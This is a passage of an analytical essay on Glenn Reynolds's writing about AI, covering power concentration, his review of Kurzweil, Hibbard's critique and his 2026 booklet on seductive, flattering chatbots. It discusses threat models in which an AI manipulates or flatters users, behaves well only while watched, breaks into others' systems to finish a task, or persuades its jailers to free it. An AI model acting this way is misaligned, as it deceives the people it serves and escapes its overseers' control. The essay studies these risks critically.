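Reynolds distrusts experts, so the criticism that he favours them doesn't fit him well. The criticism that he treats the outcome as inevitable applies better, because if cheaper tools automatically shift power to individuals, voters have no need to ask who owns the tools.

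### Would a superhuman machine be a tool?

Reynolds's forecast rests on an argument that looks like this when written out:

1. Technology makes tools cheaper and more powerful.
2. Individuals can get hold of cheap tools.
3. A tool does what its holder wants.
4. So, as tools improve, individuals can do more of what they want.
5. Superhuman AI will be the most powerful tool yet.
6. So superhuman AI will empower individuals more than anything before it.

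The third premise hardly needs stating for blogs and recording software, which have no goals of their own. But a superhuman machine with its own goals might not do what its holder wanted, so it would not be a tool in this sense, and the fifth premise would be false. The first two premises would then count against Reynolds, because cheaper and more powerful machines would mean more agents pursuing aims their holders did not choose.

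An owner would also find it hard to stay in charge. I. J. Good's machine, in the definition Vinge quotes, surpasses everyone at intellectual activities. These include planning and persuasion, so an owner who disagreed with the machine would be at a disadvantage in the argument.

Kurzweil's merger of people and machines is one way to repair the argument, since it leaves no separate agent to disobey. But it assumes that people who gained godlike powers by merging would still want recognisably human things, and they might lose the wishes they had hoped to fulfil. In Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*, Walker discusses Kurzweil's earlier assumption that vastly more capable minds would still have goals that people today could understand. Walker found this "dubious in the extreme", and had the impression that Kurzweil had since rethought it.

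Alternatively, engineers might build a superhuman machine that reliably obeys. It would then be a tool, but ordinary people might not control it. Pethokoukis, in *Superintelligence soon*, describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a committee from an American company and the government controls superintelligent AI. Life becomes wonderful in almost every way, but the committee could use obedient machines to stay in power. This would also undermine Reynolds's pack, because rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse orders, and a ruler with obedient machines would need far fewer of them.

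Reynolds now doubts that people will stay in charge of even much weaker systems. In The Blaze's *Veteran conservative blogger sounds alarm about seductive AI*, he says there is "no reason why AI couldn't be designed to manipulate human beings". Such a system would be its designer's tool rather than its user's. Encounter Books' description of his 2026 booklet, *Seductive AI*, calls being highly useful "the subtlest form of seduction there is". The longer description at Browns Books warns that people may eventually be unable even to imagine doing anything without AI. This is a considerable change of emphasis from 2006, when Reynolds admired people who used technology to do things for themselves.

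### Who holds the strongest AI in 2026?

People still use AI mostly as a tool, so the AI of 2026 allows a partial test of Reynolds's thesis, and some of the evidence favours him. Fortune's *Something big is happening in AI* (2026) is a commentary on an essay by Matt Shumer, who laments how few people are shaping the future and then describes making entire apps from a few sentences of instructions. The Fortune writer thinks the second point matters more, and that AI could be "the greatest democratizing event of all time".

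In a New Republic review of *An Army of Davids*, quoted in Rough Type's *Rosen on Reynolds*, Rosen mocked Reynolds for making a hero of "the guy without any expertise". Someone who cannot program but can now produce a working app fits that description, which helps Reynolds's case against Rosen.

But few organisations can make the strongest models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter that the dominant ones come from companies like Anthropic and OpenAI and "a tiny handful" of others. In the Fordham Law Review, Cohen (2025) argues that the owners of the largest technology platforms hold personal power that reaches across borders. This power comes partly from how they have arranged control of their companies, and partly from running services that millions or even billions of people cannot avoid. Cohen says they have never had to accept more accountability in return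 for greater size. Their companies have grown during the two decades in which Reynolds expected large organisations to shrink.

Both sets of evidence can be right because using AI and making it are separate businesses. The minimum efficient scale has fallen for people who write software with AI, since using a model is cheap. It is enormous for those who make the AI, because training one of the strongest models takes data centres that no individual could afford. Reynolds owned the computer in his basement studio, whereas someone who builds an app with a leading model usually rents access from a company that can raise the price or withdraw the model.

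Open-weight models narrow this gap. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The best of them trail the strongest closed models by some months, so individuals can soon own something close to what the leading companies now rent out. But individuals still depend on large developers being willing to give models away. One of the main ones is Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models.

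How much a delay of some months matters depends on the speed of progress. Suppose, purely for illustration, that open-weight models are six months behind:

- If capability doubles every year, the leaders are ahead by a factor of 2^(6/12), or about 1.4.
- If it doubles every two months, they are ahead by a factor of 2^(6/2), or 8.
- If it doubles every month, they are ahead by a factor of 2^6, or 64.

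As progress speeds up, the same delay leaves the Davids further behind the Goliaths. Unless the delay shrinks too, the gap would widen as the singularity approaches, when Reynolds expected it to close.

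## How seriously did Reynolds take the dangers of smarter-than-human AI?

What chapter 12 says about AI risk is unconfirmed, because the chapter is not freely available online and reviewers of *An Army of Davids* did not discuss the subject. John Walker's Fourmilab review, for example, discusses the risk of bad people using better tools, not the risk of AI itself.

The evidence closest in date to *An Army of Davids* is Reynolds's review of *The Singularity Is Near*, which The Wall Street Journal published on 1 October 2005, five months before his own book came out. He treats hostile AI as a real possibility in the review but says very little about it. By 2026 he had written a booklet on the dangers of AI, though it is mostly about machines that need not be smarter than people.

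### What he feared in 2005

Reynolds opens his review with the bearded man of newspaper cartoons whose sign says the end is nigh, then assures readers that Kurzweil's book is about beginnings, not endings. Vinge, by contrast, had expected the human era to end. But Reynolds also calls the book "partly a cautionary tale" and repeats its warnings that people may have to fight engineered germs, "deadly military nanobots" and powerful "unfriendly" AIs "scheming against those of us with mere natural intelligence". In the early 2000s, "unfriendly AI" was the usual term for advanced AI whose goals are not safe for people. Reynolds puts "unfriendly" in quotation marks but does not explain it.

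Reynolds reports that Kurzweil thinks these threats are manageable. He finds Kurzweil's "chilling scenarios" more credible because they come from an optimist rather than one of the usual scaremongers. This is sensible reasoning, since an enthusiast for technology has little reason to exaggerate its dangers, but it lends weight only to the scenarios Kurzweil described. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, points out that the book's main section on dangers has scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI, so the scenarios that impressed Reynolds were probably about those two technologies.

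Some of his readers took hostile AI less seriously than he did. Zenpundit's blog post *A POINT OF SINGULARITY* quoted the review at length. A commenter named Sean wrote that a self-organised AI like Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, required too big a leap of faith.

### The remedies he endorsed

The remedies in the review are Kurzweil's, and Reynolds calls the case for them "persuasive". Kurzweil rejects relinquishment because, he argues, if responsible researchers gave up a dangerous technology, the work would go underground and end up with irresponsible people. He wants society to start preparing its defences early instead.

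That preparation includes rules for researchers. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on how to handle recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. The resulting guidelines require special precautions for dangerous pathogens and restrict the riskiest work. Kurzweil also wants much more research into antiviral drugs, fast vaccine production, defensive nanotechnology and AI "designed to remain friendly".

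These measures suit germs much better than they suit AI. A sealed laboratory can hold a microbe, but a captive superhuman mind might persuade someone to open the door. Vaccine research also has a known method and a clear test of success. "Designed to remain friendly" describes a goal, and the review gives no method for achieving it or checking that engineers had succeeded.

### Slow governments and fast curves

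Reynolds contributes more of his own thinking when he asks whether anyone will act in time. Political systems lag behind technology, and he thinks this is often good. His example is a House subcommittee hearing he attended in the 1980s on whether the United States should build a network like Minitel, a text-only system funded by the French state and promoted at the time as the wave of the future. The internet made Minitel obsolete before Congress could pay for an American copy.

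Delay helped in that case because the best thing Congress could do was nothing. Reynolds recognises that delay would not help against Kurzweil's dangers, where somebody has to act. He notes how slowly government adapts to changes in employment, shifts in trade and new diseases such as avian flu, and asks what will happen "when the curve is an exponential one".

A simple calculation shows why the shape of the curve matters. Suppose that lawmakers start debating a technology when its power is 1, and compare steady growth of 1 a year with doubling every year:

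- If the law takes five years, the technology has reached 6 with steady growth and 32 with doubling.
- If the law takes ten years, it has reached 11 with steady growth and 1,024 with doubling.

A lawmaker used to steady growth will write rules for a much weaker technology than the one the rules have to govern.

Reynolds then suggests that slow government may not matter, because private firms could do the job. He cites Kurzweil's example of computer viruses, which entrepreneurs seem to have held back faster and more effectively than any government agency could have. He also imagines a company earning billions from rapid vaccines once genetic engineering is common.

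The virus example depends on conditions that might not hold for unfriendly AI. Computer viruses attack constantly, their victims will pay for protection, and antivirus firms learn from each attack in time to stop the next one. A superhuman machine that turned against people might not leave anyone a second chance to stop it. The market incentive is also weaker, because a developer that spends heavily on safety bears the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to others.

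But Reynolds does not rely entirely on the market. He ends by saying he would "feel more comfortable" if more people started following Kurzweil's advice soon, before the singularity arrives. This is mild wording, given that his list includes hostile superhuman machines.

### Hibbard's complaint

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, liked Kurzweil's book but thought it failed to deal with the dangers of AI. Hibbard posted an early version of this criticism to a mailing list on 4 October 2005, three days after Reynolds's review, in a thread called "Kurzweil reviewed in the Wall Street Journal".

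Kurzweil's main reassurance is that AI will be embedded in human bodies and brains, and so will reflect human values "because it will be us". Hibbard asks who "us" refers to, and expects it to be the wealthy and powerful first. He thinks unregulated AI would extend existing military and economic competition until the gap in intelligence between some people and others was wider than the gap between people and their pets today. He adds that the same argument would apply to nuclear weapons, which "we" also build and control, yet nobody thinks an open market should handle those. In a newspaper article with the computer scientist Bill Joy, Kurzweil himself had just argued against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

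Hibbard also disputes Kurzweil's claim that no purely technical strategy against dangerous AI would work, because a greater intelligence will always get round the measures of a lesser one. That claim fits badly with the call for friendly AI that Reynolds found persuasive. Hibbard answers that it holds only for a machine that wants to get round the measures, so designers should build machines that do not want to. He expects some people to build machines that do, and would use law-abiding AIs to find and eliminate those machines.

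Hibbard's distinction between restraining a machine and shaping what it wants is useful, but shaping what it wants is also difficult. Designers would need to know how to give a machine the right wishes, and how to tell whether it has them or only behaves well while they are watching. The law-abiding AIs would also have to be strong enough to win.

Much of the complaint applies to Reynolds too. He names the risk, which is more than many writers on technology did in 2005, but he doesn't explain why engineers who wanted a helpful machine might end up with one that schemes against them. On prevention, he repeats a phrase of Kurzweil's. He had little room for more in a short newspaper review of somebody else's book, though he used some of it on Minitel. As one might expect of a law professor, he was interested in how institutions respond to danger, and he said much less about what makes a machine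 dangerous.

Reynolds and Hibbard also disagree about who should act. Hibbard wants binding public rules for AI, while Reynolds doubts that government can keep up and looks to entrepreneurs. His other defence, the alert citizens he calls "a pack, not a herd", depends on decent people outnumbering the bad ones, which is little help against a machine that can outthink them all.

### *Seductive AI*

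In his February 2026 essay, Reynolds suggested that the engineered germs had arguably already arrived. *Glenn Reynolds Jumps The Shark At Warp Speed* quotes the passage, in which he blames Chinese laboratories with American funding, apparently for COVID-19, whose origin is still in dispute. For AI, he pointed readers to his next book, *Seductive AI*, a 48-page booklet that Encounter Books published on 12 May 2026.

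It begins with the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. Folks, who reviewed the booklet for the University Bookman, writes that a scientist in the film builds a supercomputer, which the United States puts in charge of its nuclear weapons. The computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, tells people that freedom is an illusion and offers them permanent peace in return for permanent obedience.

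Reynolds uses the film mainly as a contrast. In a line quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Review of Seductive AI* (2026), he wonders whether the easiest way to conquer the world "isn't nuclear weapons, but cuteness, or sexiness, or simply friendliness". A machine that works this way does not need superhuman intelligence, or even a mind. Folks quotes him as saying that the machine that flatters you "doesn't think at all" and only mimics traits people value, because its makers programmed it to.

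Reynolds expects this to get worse. In The Blaze's interview *People are 'losing contact with objective reality,' warns Glenn 'Instapundit' Reynolds*, he says that machines improve every year while people stay about the same, and that people's ability to see through manipulation "is a flat line". If machines keep getting better at manipulation, they will eventually exceed that ability. This may happen long before they surpass people in general, since manipulation is only one skill.

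This explains how harm arises, which Reynolds's 2005 review did not. It also conflicts with his earlier optimism, because in 2006 he expected technology to make people smarter, and a flat line would mean it doesn't. The line may not be quite flat, because people learn to distrust old tricks such as junk email, and software can help them spot new ones. But they usually learn after the trick has worked on a lot of people.

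The booklet describes three kinds of seduction. Michael Rosen, who reviewed it for the Washington Examiner, reports that the crudest is the sexbot, a robot more attractive than any human partner. Reynolds thinks that if such robots became common, they would "virtually end humanity as we know it in a couple of generations" because people would stop having children. This is arithmetically possible. A population replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman, so if the average fell to 0.5, each generation would be about a quarter the size of the one before, and the second would be about 6 per cent of the original. But this makes the extreme assumption that nearly everyone would prefer the robots, and people who still wanted children would make up more of each new generation. Folks notes that the robots now on sale are reportedly primitive and do little more than repeat what their owners say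 or follow direct orders.

AI companions, the booklet's "lovable AI buddy," are already widely used. MIT Media Lab's *we need to prepare for addictive intelligence* says that one provider, Replika, grew out of an attempt to recreate a dead friend and now has millions of users. The article fairly calls the spread of companions a real-world experiment with uncertain effects. Reynolds told The Blaze that there are now enough stories, such as those of women marrying their AI boyfriends, that nobody can dismiss the idea as ridiculous. These stories show that some users form strong attachments, but not how common this is or whether those users would otherwise have had human company.

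Reynolds calls the third kind "seductive suck-ups", chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. Rosen quotes the columnist Ian MacRae, who says this flattery "is calculated" and meant to influence. Reynolds doesn't need a claim that strong, because a model trained on users' ratings will learn to flatter if users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, even if nobody planned it.

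### Does manipulation need a brilliant machine?

Research on persuasion supports Reynolds's claim that raw brain power "isn't the best way" to manipulate people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and telling it how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent. Both methods made more difference than the size of the model, so a model does not have to be among the most capable to change minds. The methods worked largely by getting the model to supply more information, not by making it more charming, and they also made what it said less accurate.

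AI can also influence people by flattering them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human respondents did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model. Flattery made participants surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, so companies have a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

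These experiments measured the effects of short exchanges. Reynolds's larger prediction is that people will gradually hand over their judgement and relationships. Testing that would require following users for years.

### A lawyer's remedy

Reynolds's main proposal is that AI companies should owe their users a fiduciary duty. The law imposes this duty on people such as lawyers and trustees, whose greater knowledge forces others to trust them. According to the Washington Examiner, the companies would have to act in users' interests and in good faith, disclose conflicts of interest and keep confidences. If a chatbot broke these rules, its maker would be liable "exactly as if" a human employee had done it. A chatbot would clearly breach the duty if it recommended a product without revealing that the AI company earned a commission.

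Flattery is a harder case because the user enjoys it and may not feel harmed. A court would have to decide that a person's real interests differ from what the person keeps choosing, an awkward position for a writer who trusts individuals as much as Reynolds does. Folks also raises a legal doubt, because he doesn't know of any ruling on whether chatbots would have protection similar to Section 230, the American law that protects online companies from lawsuits over what other people post on their sites.

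The proposal fits Reynolds's old distrust of slow government, since injured users can sue without waiting for a new agency. But his view of private firms has changed. In 2005 he hoped they would supply the defences, and now he wants the law to restrain them.

Reynolds also hopes people will come to value what is distinctively human, and sees early signs of this in the vandalism of technology companies' billboards and the abuse of delivery robots. Rosen replies that such destruction is hardly praiseworthy and could lead to worse. Reynolds compares AI to demons and djinn, and says the traditional advice is to refuse to deal with them at all. Rosen objects that Jewish tradition also has helpful beings, such as the maggid, a spirit that inspires the person it visits, and the golem, which was dangerous but protected persecuted communities. Reynolds's own legal remedy, a duty to users, supports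 Rosen here because it makes sense only if people keep using AI.

Folks praises the booklet but wishes Reynolds would treat the subject at greater length. He says Reynolds takes no side on whether the benefits of AI outweigh its harms, and does not claim to know how to regulate it without losing the benefits.

### Has he dismissed the risk of a takeover?

In the passages that reviewers quote, Reynolds never says that an AI takeover by force is impossible or even unlikely, though publicity for the booklet can give that impression. Anchoring Truths' *Seductive AI with Prof. Glenn Reynolds*, a podcast page, says that while other people worry about rogue superintelligent machines, he argues that "the real danger is far more subtle". But when he asks about the easiest way to conquer the world, he treats conquest as possible. He seems to rank a violent takeover below seduction as a danger, partly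 because seduction has already begun and needs no further breakthrough.

The experiments on persuasion do not support that ranking. They show that weaker machines can manipulate people, which does not make stronger machines safer. A machine could also do harm without charming anyone, for instance by breaking into other people's computer systems to finish a task. A fiduciary duty to users would do little to protect the owners of those systems, who might never have used the machine. And if a machine tried to take over, suing afterwards would not help.

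The two dangers may also be harder to separate than Reynolds's contrast with *Colossus* suggests. Vinge's imprisoned machine escapes by giving its jailers advice that sounds helpful. If people are as easy to fool as Reynolds says, a superhuman machine seeking power would have less need of nuclear weapons, so his argument about seduction is a reason to take the older fear more seriously.
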